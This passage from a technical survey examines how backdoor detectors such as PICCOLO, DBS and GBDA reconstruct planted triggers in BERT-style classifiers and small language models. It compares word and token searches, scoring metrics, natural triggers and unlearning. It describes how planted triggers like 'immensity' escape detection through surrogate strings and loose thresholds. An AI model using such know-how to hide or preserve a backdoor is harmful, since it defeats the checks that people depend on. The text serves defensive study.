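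*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that a string of byte-pair encoding tokens is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is, so a tester needs to check only two pairs in a three-token string. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that adding tokens to the end of a non-canonical string can't make it canonical, both for byte-pair encoding and for WordPiece, the method BERT uses. A search that builds strings from left to right can therefore drop a string as soon as it becomes non-canonical.

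Guo and colleagues tokenised their altered texts again before measuring the attack's success, much as Wallace and colleagues did during their search. This excludes token sequences that stop working once they are written as text, and it may also reveal a trigger that the tokens alone would miss. Suppose a search returned "imm", "ens" and "ity" for the trigger "immensity". A backdoor trained on the split "im", "men" and "sity" might not respond to them, because their embeddings are different. Joined into text and tokenised again, they become the split used in training and flip every prediction. *Broken Tokens?* reports that language models perform well on ordinary tasks despite unusual splits, so the split may often make little difference. A planted trigger could be an exception, because it appeared only in its canonical split during training.

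Researchers have shown that the tokens change, but it is a guess that this contributes to missed backdoors. The change isn't needed to explain the missed backdoor in model 231, because the search there chose the wrong tokens from the start.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A search can also end at a string that works for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Tao and colleagues found that "compelling refreshing refreshing", like the word "tomatoes", turned negative film reviews positive in a normally trained model. They found 315 such natural triggers in 56 image and text models, and existing backdoor scanners found at most 65 of them.

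In *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors*, Shen, Liu and colleagues give more examples from models they downloaded. The phrase "giving four because" makes a model for Yelp reviews label negative reviews as positive. People probably write this phrase when they give four stars, which would explain the effect. The phrase "torpedoes cyber filmmaking" makes a film-review model label even glowing reviews as negative. This is harder to explain, although "torpedoes" sounds hostile.

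Such strings can be easy to find. On a film-review model with natural triggers, DBS searched for strings of every length from 1 to 64 tokens. The strings it found had an average ASR of 89%, and ASR rose with string length.

Poisoning a model adds a trigger but doesn't necessarily remove the natural ones, so a backdoored model can have both. A search that stops at a natural trigger misses the planted one, and the two may not be close in spelling or embedding. A token search has more opportunities to stop at a natural trigger than a word search does, because it can also use fragments that don't form words. Liu and colleagues found that PICCOLO raised more false alarms when it searched over tokens, which they attribute to non-word strings with a high ASR on clean models.

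Natural triggers are known to exist, but it is harder to show that one of them led a search away from a planted trigger. A tester can get some evidence by trying the recovered string on a clean model for the same task. If "im van duty" also flipped 60% of the texts there, most of its effect in model 231 would probably be unrelated to the backdoor. Such a result is plausible, since the words PICCOLO recovered from one clean model reached an ASR of 0.55.

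### Lower temperatures instead of words

A search over tokens can also handle the region of low loss around the trigger. In DBS, this region shrinks as the temperature falls, so a mixture of tokens has to move closer to a real token to keep its loss low. By the end, the weights are one-hot, so the result doesn't need to be rounded to a token.

Shen and colleagues report that on model 216 from TrojAI's round 8, a question-answering model, DBS first fell into a false zone, then escaped by backtracking and recovered the planted trigger. DBS's ten positions are as independent as GBDA's, so independence alone doesn't make a token search fail.

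Backtracking may also help when a search gets stuck at a string like "im van duty", depending on the string's loss. If a two-label classifier keeps a text's original label, it gives the target label a probability below 0.5, so the loss on that text is above 0.69. If 30% of the texts keep their label, the average loss is at least 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21, even if the loss on the others is zero. With a bound of 0.3, DBS could accept such a string. But if the classifier gives the target label a probability of only 0.05 on the texts that don't flip, the loss on each of them is 3.0 and the average is at least 0.9, so DBS would reject the string and continue.

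Lower temperatures don't help against natural triggers and other surrogates with a very low loss. A one-hot result can also turn into different tokens when it is written as text and tokenised again. A word search largely avoids the second problem because it starts from words and uses the tokeniser's own splits.

### When a near miss is enough

A surrogate trigger can be enough to flag a model, but only if its ASR is high. PICCOLO's threshold is 0.9, so "im van duty", with an ASR of 0.7, would not flag model 231. Repeating the test on new texts would be very unlikely to change this, because a string that flips 70% of texts on average has about a 0.8% chance of flipping at least 19 of 20.

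A threshold of 0.65 would catch model 231, but it is only 0.10 above what one clean model reached, and "tomatoes" would pass either threshold or come very close. The right threshold therefore depends on what clean models for the same task can reach. A tester who has several clean models can set it with more confidence than one who has only the suspect model.

Recovering part of the trigger can also be enough to detect the backdoor if the detector has a second test. In model 22, for example, the word "belief" was enough. A fragment like "im" is less useful for such a test because it occurs in many other words.

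Even a string too weak to flag a model can indicate the target label. If insertions towards "positive" reach an ASR of 0.7 and those towards "negative" reach only 0.2, the tester has a reason to spend more time on "positive".

### Removing the backdoor and tracing the attacker

Removal depends more on which string the tester has found. Shen and colleagues remove a backdoor by unlearning: they insert the recovered trigger into clean texts, keep the correct labels and train the model further, so that it learns to ignore the string. They used 10% of the original training data and put the recovered trigger in a fifth of those texts. On 20 backdoored models for each task, the averages were:

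| Task | Accuracy before and after | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.909, 0.892 | 0.980, 0.051 |
| Named entities | 0.978, 0.959 | 0.957, 0.032 |
| Question answering | 0.727, 0.720 | 0.998, 0.091 |

These are good results, but Shen and colleagues stress that removal needs an accurate estimate of the trigger. They don't break the results down by how closely the recovered strings matched the planted ones, so the table doesn't show how well removal would work with a surrogate. A ten-token result that contains "immensity" would teach the model to ignore that word as well, but one that contains "im van duty" might teach it only to ignore "van" and "duty".

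Experiments with natural triggers suggest that this is a real risk. Shen and colleagues hardened a film-review model by training it to ignore 64-token triggers. Triggers of about that length stopped working, but much shorter ones remained almost as effective as before, and the average ASR over all lengths from 1 to 64 fell only from 89% to 62%. When they chose a new length at each training step, the average fell to 12%. The experiments show that a model can learn to ignore one set of strings and still respond to others. They don't directly test a surrogate of the right length, because these triggers differed in length and nobody had planted them.

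The tester may not notice the failure, because "im van duty" will have a low ASR after unlearning and the backdoor will appear to be gone. Confirming that it is gone would require testing the planted trigger, which the tester doesn't have. A new search on the repaired model is the best available check, but it may miss "immensity" for the same reasons as the original search.

The exact string matters even more in an investigation. Someone who knows that the trigger is "immensity" can block texts that contain it, check past inputs to see whether anyone has used the backdoor, and search the training data for the poisoned examples. A filter for "im van duty" would stop none of the attacker's messages, and searching the training data for that string would probably find nothing.

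## How the accuracy of a reconstruction is measured

The token search on model 231 recovered the string "im van duty" instead of the planted trigger, "immensity". The string flipped only 70% of the texts, and the detector wrongly classified the backdoored model as clean. These failures can occur separately. A detector can correctly flag a backdoored model because of the wrong string, or recover part of a trigger and still classify the model as clean. Researchers therefore need separate scores for whether the detector classified the model correctly, how many texts the recovered string flips, and how closely that string matches the planted trigger.

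When a model's origin is unknown, a tester can measure only how the reconstructed string affects its output. The other scores require knowing whether the model has a backdoor and what its trigger is, so testers compute them on collections of models where this is known, such as TrojAI's.

### The verdict on the model

Detection accuracy is the share of models that a detector classifies correctly. It combines two kinds of error, so researchers also report the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The true positive rate (also called recall or detection rate) is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

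For example, Liu and colleagues report these results for PICCOLO on the 240 DistilBERT models in round 6's test set:

| | Flagged | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| 120 backdoored models | 106 | 14 |
| 120 clean models | 6 | 114 |

The detection accuracy is (106 + 114)/240 = 0.917, the true positive rate is 106/120 = 0.883 and the false positive rate is 6/120 = 0.05. Precision, the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, is 106/112 = 0.946.

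Precision depends heavily on how common backdoors are. Half of the models in this test have a backdoor, but the share among models that people download is probably much lower. Suppose it is 1%, and a company scans 10,000 models while the detector's error rates stay the same. It would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Detection accuracy would rise to 0.95, yet only 15% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The false positive rate is therefore the first thing to check when screening many models.

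A true positive rate is nearly useless without a false positive rate, because a detector that flags every model has a true positive rate of 1.0. In Shen and colleagues' ablation of DBS, the version without temperature changes found 19 of 20 backdoored models on one task, as many as the full method, but its false alarms on clean models cut the detection accuracy from 0.975 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues ran some of their tests only on backdoored models, including one in which they enlarged PICCOLO's dictionary. A larger dictionary may also contain more words that sway a clean model, which this test could not detect.

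Recall and precision can both be high even when a detector wrongly flags many of the clean models, if the test includes few of them. *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* (Guo, Wang and Cohn, 2022) tests GRABBD, a detector that searches for triggers of one or two words using the same kind of gradient estimate as UAT. It reports a recall of 0.981 and a precision of 0.946 on 53 backdoored and 11 clean models. These figures correspond to a detector that found 52 of the backdoored models and flagged 3 of the clean ones, a false positive rate of 27%. Flagging all 64 models would have given a precision of 0.83.

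The clean models that caused problems were trained to detect offensive tweets. GRABBD found that putting two offensive words before a harmless tweet changed its label almost every time, as it should with such a classifier. Guo, Wang and Cohn suggest that a person read the ten best strings before deciding whether they reveal a backdoor or an ordinary bias.

Papers also differ on what counts as finding a backdoor. Li and colleagues count a detection only if the detector identifies the correct target label. Their search by margin alone, without the CSO penalty, flagged all ten clean Flan-T5-small sentiment models but had no correct detections in any of eight groups of ten backdoored ones. It presumably flagged many of the backdoored models too, but with the wrong target label, so its true positive rate could have been close to 1 under a rule that ignored the label.

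### Scores that use the detector's confidence

Many detectors give each model a score, such as the probability that it has a backdoor. A tester can turn this score into a verdict by setting a threshold, and each threshold gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate. The curve through all these pairs of rates is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, called ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

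ROC-AUC measures how often a detector scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one. Suppose a detector gives two backdoored models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector's numbers rank the models. Halving all four numbers would leave it at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 would then miss both backdoored models. A high ROC-AUC means the detector's numbers separate the two groups well, but the tester still has to find a threshold that works on new models.

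Cross-entropy loss also penalises badly chosen probabilities. If p is the detector's probability that a model has a backdoor, the loss is −ln(p) for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. The search uses the same formula for a classifier's labels, but here it scores the detector.

TrojAI ranks entries by this loss, and its goal in rounds 6 and 7 was a loss below 0.3465. That is half the loss of a detector that always answers 0.5, which is 0.693. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.71 for the correct answer.

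A detector can miss this goal by being too sure of itself. Suppose two detectors give the same verdicts, and both are right on 90% of the models. One always gives its verdict a probability of 0.9, so its loss is

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

which meets the goal. The other always uses 0.99, so its loss is

0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.47

which doesn't. A detector that uses the same probability for every verdict needs a detection accuracy of about 89% to reach the goal, even if it picks the best possible probability.

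Two results can also rank differently on the two scores. PICCOLO's leaderboard entry had a higher ROC-AUC on the round 5 test set than on the round 7 test set (0.936 against 0.920), but its cross-entropy loss was worse (0.325 against 0.297). In round 5 it ranked backdoored models above clean ones slightly more reliably, but the probabilities it gave were less accurate.

### The effect of the recovered string

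A tester can judge a recovered string by its attack success rate (ASR) or by its inversion loss. The ASR depends only on how many labels the string flips, while the inversion loss also depends on the classifier's confidence.

Consider two strings tested on 20 texts:

| | Texts flipped | Probability of the target label | ASR | Inversion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 19 | 0.99 on 19 texts, 0.05 on one | 0.95 | 0.16 |
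| String B | 20 | 0.6 on every text | 1.00 | 0.51 |

String B has the higher ASR, but string A has the lower loss. A detector that flags models when the loss is below 0.3 would flag this one for A but not for B. PICCOLO, which uses an ASR threshold of 0.9, would flag it for either string. B may be more useful to an attacker, who only needs the label to change, but A looks more like a planted trigger because poisoning usually trains the model to be confident about the target label.

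Both scores are too optimistic if the tester computes them on the texts that guided the search. The search chose its string to suit those texts, and a detector that tests many strings keeps the best scorer, which may have done well by chance. A string that flips 80% of texts in general has a 7% chance of flipping at least 19 of a given 20. With ten such strings, the chance that at least one would pass PICCOLO's threshold would be about 51% if they behaved independently. Strings tested on the same texts aren't independent, so the real chance may differ. Scoring the chosen string on a second set of texts removes this bias. That set should contain more than 20 texts, because even if a string flips 19 of 20 fresh texts, the 95% confidence interval for its ASR runs from about 0.75 to almost 1.

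The ASR also depends on where the tester inserts the string. Guo, Wang and Cohn planted triggers at a fixed position in the training texts of two older types of network. The triggers then flipped the label of every text when inserted at that position and had no effect elsewhere, so a tester could recover the exact trigger, insert it in the wrong place and measure an ASR of zero. The same attack didn't work on BERT, where triggers tended to be effective in any position.

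Another of their tests used CARA, an attack in which a language model writes fluent poisoned sentences, all of them here containing the word "waitress". The backdoor worked on 93.8% of new sentences that CARA wrote, but inserting "waitress" into ordinary reviews changed the classifier's label for fewer than 10% of them. Guo, Wang and Cohn suspect that the classifier had learned CARA's writing style rather than the word. GRABBD's score for the classifier was above its threshold, although none of the strings it recovered contained "waitress". The attacker's chosen word is a poor standard for judging a reconstruction in this case, because it rarely activates the backdoor by itself.

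### The identity of the string

The strictest measure of identity is an exact match, which requires every token of the planted trigger in the right order, with nothing added. GRABBD recovered the exact phrase "james bond" in 45% of the combinations of model and task where it was the trigger. In the rest, which an exact match counts as failures, each of the three best strings contained at least one of the two words. For some models, "bond james", "james james" and "bond bond" also worked almost perfectly, so these models had learned to react to the individual words.

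Li and colleagues use a more lenient measure, token recall, which is the share of the trigger's tokens that occur in the recovered string. By this measure "bond james" scores 1 and "james james" scores 0.5. They add up the tokens over ten models. For one group with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", their CSO search recovered 25 of 30 tokens. This total could come from five complete triggers and five with two tokens each, or from eight complete triggers and a single token from another, so it doesn't show how many triggers were complete.

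Token recall has no penalty for extra tokens, so a search that returns ten tokens has an advantage over one that returns three. A string that contained the entire vocabulary would score 1. The remedy is to also report precision, the share of the recovered tokens that belong to the trigger. If the trigger consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", a ten-token string that includes all three has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3.

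PICCOLO produces a ranked list of likely words, and Liu and colleagues score it by where the planted trigger words rank. They report how many models have a trigger word in the top 10, top 20 and top 100. The top 10 is 0.14% of PICCOLO's 7,000 words but only 0.033% of BERT's 30,522 tokens, so a token search would have to be scored on its top 44 to cover the same share of its list. The worst rank that Liu and colleagues give for GBDA is 8,022, which is beyond the end of a 7,000-word list.

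Comparing ranks across lists of different lengths is still useful, because a tester who can check only ten candidates cares about the top 10 however long the list is. But a better rank may come partly from a shorter list. A word that splits into several tokens also has no single rank in a token search, because its tokens can rank far apart, with "im" near the top and "sity" far below it, for example.

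If a trigger has several words, Liu and colleagues count only the one with the best rank. This favours long triggers. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of putting any given trigger word in its top 10, independently of the others. By this measure, it succeeds on 30% of one-word triggers but 92% of seven-word triggers, although it recovers the same share of the words in both cases. In model 22, PICCOLO ranked one trigger word, "belief", first and another, "commentator", 330th. Counting only the best word makes this look like a success. That is fair for PICCOLO's second test, where one word can be enough to flag a model, but it would mislead a tester who wants to know the whole trigger.

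### Two strings on the same measures

The string "im van duty" does poorly on nearly all these measures. In one of GRABBD's tests, a BERT model for sorting news had the trigger "james bond", and the search also returned "jonathan bonds". This surrogate worked far better, although it has no token in common with the trigger:

| | "im van duty" | "jonathan bonds" |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | immensity | james bond |
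| ASR of the recovered string | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ASR above 0.9 | no | yes |
| Exact match | no | no |
| Trigger tokens recovered | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

A detector with an ASR threshold of 0.9 would correctly flag the news model and miss model 231, even though the news model's reconstructed string has the lower token recall. The phrase "jonathan bonds" doesn't occur in the news model's training data. Guo, Wang and Cohn attribute its effect to the embeddings, in which "jonathan" is close to "james" and "bonds" is close to "bond". Token recall scores "jonathan" the same as any other wrong word.

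The reconstruction "im van duty" scores better or worse under other measures. It recovers none of the trigger if only whole words count, because "immensity" is a single word. The search counts as a success if it is judged by the best-ranked trigger token alone, because "im" was near the top of the list.

### Thresholds tuned on similar models

Detection accuracy depends on the threshold, and a researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the test models will get a better result than someone testing a new model. Guo, Wang and Cohn flag a model when a combined score exceeds 1. The score is the ASR of the best string plus the difference between the typical ASR for the suspected target label and the typical ASR for the other labels. They describe the rule as an empirical finding and appear to have derived it from the same 64 models on which they report its recall and precision. When they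 tried longer triggers of 6, 9 and 14 words, the detector found only three of nine backdoored models.

Shen and colleagues' DBS results on each training set seem to include the quarter of the models that they used to set the loss threshold. This made little difference for sentiment models, where detection accuracy was 0.958 on the training set and 0.954 on the test set. For question answering, accuracy was 0.975 on the training set and 0.905 on the test set. Setting the threshold on some of the training models may explain part of that gap, but the test models may also have been harder.

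A separate test set solves only part of the problem, because in TrojAI the same organisers make both sets with similar attacks. In round 5, where the two sets share many triggers, Liu and colleagues' leaderboard entry, which included an added classifier, did better than PICCOLO alone. The fairest test would be to fix the threshold in advance and then use models from an attack that wasn't used to choose it.

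Testing only a few models adds further uncertainty. Li and colleagues test ten backdoored models in each condition. If a detector finds eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from 0.44 to 0.97, so a difference of one or two models between methods could easily be due to chance.

### Testing a string by removing the backdoor

A practical test of a recovered string is whether it helps to remove the backdoor. If t̂ is the recovered trigger and ĉ the suspected target label, Shen and colleagues write the aim of unlearning as finding the model parameters θ that minimise the average of

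L(f(x; θ), y) − L(f(x ⊕ t̂; θ), ĉ)

over the clean texts. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second pushes it away from the target label when t̂ is present.

The most important score is the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) after this training, which fell to 0.051 in the sentiment models that Shen and colleagues repaired. These models also misclassified about 11% of ordinary texts, so the remaining flips may be mistakes unrelated to the backdoor.

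A fall in the ASR after unlearning is evidence that the reconstructed string is accurate only if the same training without the string would have lowered the ASR less. Further training on clean texts can itself weaken a backdoor, and some of the benefit could come from training on any inserted string. Training some control models on clean texts alone and others on texts with random words inserted would separate these effects. Shen and colleagues give only the figures before and after unlearning, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from an accurate reconstruction.

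Guo, Wang and Cohn also warn that if a tester adds too many texts with the recovered string, the model may associate the string with the correct label, which would create a new backdoor pattern. This could happen, for example, if the tester inserted the string only into negative reviews, because the string would then predict "negative". They recommend discarding a backdoored model and starting again. A tester who keeps the model should insert the string into texts of every class and then check that it no longer changes the model's label in either direction.

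Word recall counts every trigger word equally, but rare words are more useful to an investigator who wants to trace the attacker. Model 22's trigger contains both "belief" and "regardlessly", and recovering either one gives a word recall of 1 in 7. A search of past messages for "belief" would return many innocent ones, but hardly anyone writes "regardlessly", so a message that contains it probably came from the attacker.

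## What the comparisons of word-level and token-level search found

In an ablation, Liu and colleagues made PICCOLO search over tokens instead of words and left the rest of the detector unchanged. Detection accuracy on the 480 test models from TrojAI's round 6 fell from 0.907 to 0.819. Most other published comparisons are between detectors that differ in several ways at once, so they are weaker evidence of the effect of searching over words or tokens.

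### Changing only the unit

Half of the 480 models are backdoored, and the ablation gives separate counts for the two architectures:

| Architecture and unit | Backdoored models found (of 120) | Clean models flagged (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, words | 106 | 6 |
| DistilBERT, tokens | 87 | 15 |
| GPT, words | 107 | 12 |
| GPT, tokens | 107 | 26 |

PICCOLO made 45 errors when it searched over words and 87 when it searched over tokens. Of the 42 extra errors, 23 were false alarms on clean models and 19 were missed backdoors.

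The drop in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 4 to 13 percentage points. In the earlier test of insertion positions, moving the unknown word changed accuracy by about 4 points on DistilBERT and 1 point on GPT. Switching to tokens lowered it by more, about 12 points on DistilBERT and 6 on GPT.

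The thresholds may have put the token version at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues chose them for a detector that searches over words. Stricter thresholds would have reduced the token version's false alarms but made it miss more backdoors. On DistilBERT it already raised more false alarms and missed more backdoors than the word version, so retuning could have narrowed the gap there but probably not closed it.

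The token search also seems to lose accuracy for different reasons on the two architectures. On DistilBERT, it missed more backdoors than the word search, which fits the explanation that it gets stuck at wrong combinations of word pieces. On GPT, it found as many backdoored models as the word search, and the whole loss came from false alarms. A shorter list of candidates might have prevented these even without tying the pieces of a word together.

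### The other parts of PICCOLO

The same ablation removed two other parts of PICCOLO, one at a time, and both mattered more than the unit:

| Version | Backdoored models found (of 240) | Clean models flagged (of 240) | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PICCOLO | 213 | 18 | 0.907 |
| Tokens instead of words | 194 | 41 | 0.819 |
| Gumbel-softmax instead of tanh and delayed normalisation | 174 | 42 | 0.776 |
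| No discriminativity analysis | 145 | 16 | 0.769 |

Without the discriminativity analysis, PICCOLO uses only its ASR test of single words and pairs, which detected 145 of the 240 backdoored models. Adding the analysis detected 68 more, with only two additional false alarms. So for more than a quarter of the backdoored models, the word search didn't produce a word or pair that passed the ASR test, and PICCOLO detected them only through the discriminativity analysis.

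On these models, the version that searched over words with Gumbel-softmax did worse than the version that searched over tokens with PICCOLO's own way of adjusting the weights, so searching over words did not make up for the weaker optimiser.

### PICCOLO against GBDA

Liu and colleagues also compared PICCOLO with their adapted version of GBDA, the token search based on Gumbel-softmax. On the round 6 test models, GBDA found 165 of the 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 70 of the 240 clean ones, an accuracy of 0.698. On 1,967 models from round 5, PICCOLO's accuracy was 0.886 and GBDA's was 0.705. The two methods took about the same time per model.

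It would be a mistake to credit this whole gap to the unit. GBDA also lacks the discriminativity analysis and normalises its weights at every step. The token version of PICCOLO lies between the two detectors and allows a rough division of the gap on round 6:

| Detector | Unit | Errors on 480 models |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | tokens | 145 |
| PICCOLO, token version | tokens | 87 |
| PICCOLO | words | 45 |

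PICCOLO made 100 fewer errors than GBDA. Switching from tokens to words accounts for 42 of the 100, and everything else accounts for 58. This split could differ if the word encoding were added to GBDA first, because the parts of PICCOLO fix some of the same errors. Adding up the three accuracy losses in the ablation would predict an accuracy of about 0.55 for a detector with none of the three parts, but GBDA reached 0.698.

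The results for different triggers also suggest that the unit is only part of the explanation. These are the shares of backdoored models that each detector found:

| Trigger | Round 5: PICCOLO | Round 5: GBDA | Round 6: PICCOLO | Round 6: GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Single word | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Phrase or sentence | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
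| Several triggers | 0.93 | 0.71 | none | none |

A single character such as "n" or "]" is normally one token, so a search over tokens does not have to assemble it from pieces. PICCOLO still led by 21 points on character triggers in round 5. Its lead on single-word triggers was larger, at 30 points, as expected if splitting words into tokens makes them harder to find. In round 6, however, its lead was about 10 points for both types, though only 39 models had a single-word trigger.

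Another comparison comes close to a control experiment. Liu and colleagues followed T-Miner's setup to train 103 models of an older type that take whole words as input, so a word and a token are the same thing. PICCOLO classified 97 of these models correctly and GBDA 96. PICCOLO's advantage disappeared when words were no longer split, but so did the benefit of its other parts. The simplest explanation may be that these models were easy for both detectors.

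### Triggers with split words

The word encoding should help most when a trigger contains a word that the tokeniser splits, like "immensity". In round 5, 357 backdoored models have such a trigger. GBDA missed 197 of them, and PICCOLO caught 160 of those 197. In round 6, GBDA missed 70 of 187 such models, and PICCOLO caught 59 of the 70.

Liu and colleagues report how many models PICCOLO caught that GBDA missed, but not how many GBDA caught that PICCOLO missed. The round 5 count alone would therefore be consistent with PICCOLO finding as few as 160 of the 357 models, the same number that GBDA found.

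PICCOLO's total number of misses narrows this down. It missed 140 backdoored models in the whole of round 5, so it must have found at least 217 of the 357. In round 6 it missed 34 in total, so it must have found at least 153 of the 187:

| | GBDA found | PICCOLO found |
|---|---|---|
| Round 5, 357 models | 160 (45%) | 217 to 320 (61% to 90%) |
| Round 6, 187 models | 117 (63%) | 153 to 176 (82% to 94%) |

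PICCOLO was therefore better on these triggers even under the least favourable assumption.

Split words seem to be hard for GBDA. In round 6 it missed 37% of the models with a split word in the trigger and 16% of the others. In round 5 it missed 55% and about 27%. But a long phrase is more likely than a single word to contain a split word, and GBDA also did worse on phrases. Comparing triggers with the same number of words would separate the effect of split words from that of length, but the published counts don't allow that.

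### Where the trigger words ranked

The comparison of recovered words covers the 24 backdoored models in round 6's training set. Liu and colleagues ranked the candidates from each search and recorded the position of the best-placed trigger word:

| Best rank of a trigger word | PICCOLO, DistilBERT | GBDA, DistilBERT | PICCOLO, GPT | GBDA, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 to 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
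| 21 to 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 100 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

PICCOLO ranked a trigger word in the top 20 for 21 of the 24 models, and GBDA did so for 6. PICCOLO's worst case was rank 2,550, on a DistilBERT model.

GBDA's longer list explains little of the difference. PICCOLO still leads on DistilBERT, by 11 models to 4, when its top 20 is compared with GBDA's top 100, which is roughly the same share of each list.

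This is the best evidence that the word search recovers more of the trigger, but the two detectors again differ in more than whether they search over words or tokens. Liu and colleagues found that PICCOLO's delayed normalisation also helped trigger words to stand out. The ablation doesn't show whether searching over words improves recovery, because it measures how many models the token version classified correctly, not which tokens it recovered.

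### Token searches that did better

DBS, the token search that lowers its temperature in stages, had a detection accuracy of 0.954 on the round 6 test models. That is about 22 errors, half as many as PICCOLO made. Shen and colleagues ran several other token searches on the same test set, including UAT, which swaps one real token for another, and ASCC, which penalises spread-out weights. Together with the results for PICCOLO and GBDA, they give this order:

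| Detector | Unit | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DBS | tokens | 0.954 |
| PICCOLO | words | 0.907 |
| UAT | tokens | 0.854 |
| PICCOLO, token version | tokens | 0.819 |
| ASCC | tokens | 0.766 |
| GBDA | tokens | 0.698 |

The best and worst token searches are 26 points apart, nearly three times the drop in PICCOLO's ablation. A genetic algorithm, which mutates strings of tokens and uses no gradients, reached 0.798 on a smaller sample, well above GBDA. Liu and colleagues compared PICCOLO with GBDA because it was a leading method of its time, but it is one of the weaker token searches.

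The comparison between DBS and PICCOLO is indirect. Shen and colleagues tested DBS against four other methods but not against PICCOLO, even though all six people who developed PICCOLO also worked on DBS. They set DBS's threshold using a quarter of the training models, which is only 12 models in round 6, but it is unknown how much tuning PICCOLO's thresholds in the same way would improve its accuracy.

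On round 7, where the models recognise names, the two detectors scored almost the same. PICCOLO was ahead on the training models (0.943 against 0.917) and DBS on the test models (0.916 against 0.898), where UAT scored 0.897. The sets differ slightly because Shen and colleagues used 540 of the 576 models. There is no published result for PICCOLO on round 8's question-answering models, where DBS scored 0.905 on the test set and UAT 0.783.

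The accuracy of a token-level search also depends on other parts of the method. In DBS, removing the temperature changes lowered accuracy by 30 to 38 points, and removing backtracking lowered it by about 8, close to the drop when PICCOLO searched over tokens instead of words.

### A second look at the recovered triggers

In 2023, researchers developing a filter that paraphrases incoming texts ran PICCOLO on the same 24 backdoored training models. They concluded that the triggers it recovered usually differed completely from the planted ones, and published ten recovered items for each model.

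An exact match appears in only three of the 24 lists: the character "e" in model 21, "commentator" in model 22 and "fortress" in model 38. Liu and colleagues had reported a trigger word in the top ten for 16 of these models. Some of the other lists contain near matches, such as "[" for the trigger "]" and "examination" for a phrase containing "self-examination". The list for model 22 also has "doctrine", which is close in meaning to the trigger word "belief".

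This result may not contradict the earlier one, because its lists don't look like the output of a word search. They contain fragments such as "zuka" and "umen" and code strings such as "inventoryQuantity", which don't belong in a dictionary of common English words. Some items, such as "commentator", also appear twice in the same list, which shouldn't happen if the list ranks the words of one dictionary. Ten positions that each hold their own token would produce this kind of list. The run therefore probably searched over tokens, perhaps with a later version of the software. If so, the low number of matches is little evidence about PICCOLO's word search, and it is consistent with the poor ranks of the trigger words in GBDA's token search.

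The researchers also inserted each planted trigger into 200 product reviews. The triggers flipped the classification of 87% to 100% of the reviews on the 12 DistilBERT models, but only 73% to 94% on the 12 GPT models. Only one of the GPT triggers exceeded PICCOLO's ASR threshold of 0.9. This may explain why switching to tokens did not reduce detections on GPT in the ablation. If the test models are similar, even a perfect reconstruction would often fail the ASR test. Most detections would then have to depend on a surrogate trigger or on the dot product, so keeping the pieces of the true word together would help less.

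### Tests on large language models

Li and colleagues compared the searches on large language models used as classifiers, two Flan-T5 models and two Qwen3 models. The models sorted film reviews into two classes and questions into seven topics. The researchers planted either "Tell me seriously" or "mb" as the trigger. The training examples containing the trigger had changed labels in one set of models and correct labels in another. They trained ten models for each condition. Their own method is the token search with the CSO penalty, which suppresses words typical of the target class.

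The next table shows how many tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously" each method recovered at the higher of two poisoning rates. Each row combines the two kinds of poisoning, so the maximum is 60 tokens from 20 models.

| Model and task | CSO | Margin alone | UAT | PICCOLO | DBS | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | 57 | 2 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-small, topics | 55 | 13 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
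| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 58 | 11 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 55 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 59 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 55 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 55 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For "mb", which is a single token, the maximum is 20:

| Model and task | CSO | Margin alone | UAT | DBS | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | 20 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
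| Flan-T5-small, topics | 19 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 19 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 20 | 20 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 20 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

PICCOLO is missing from this comparison because its word list does not include "mb", although one published table lists its score as 0 out of 10.

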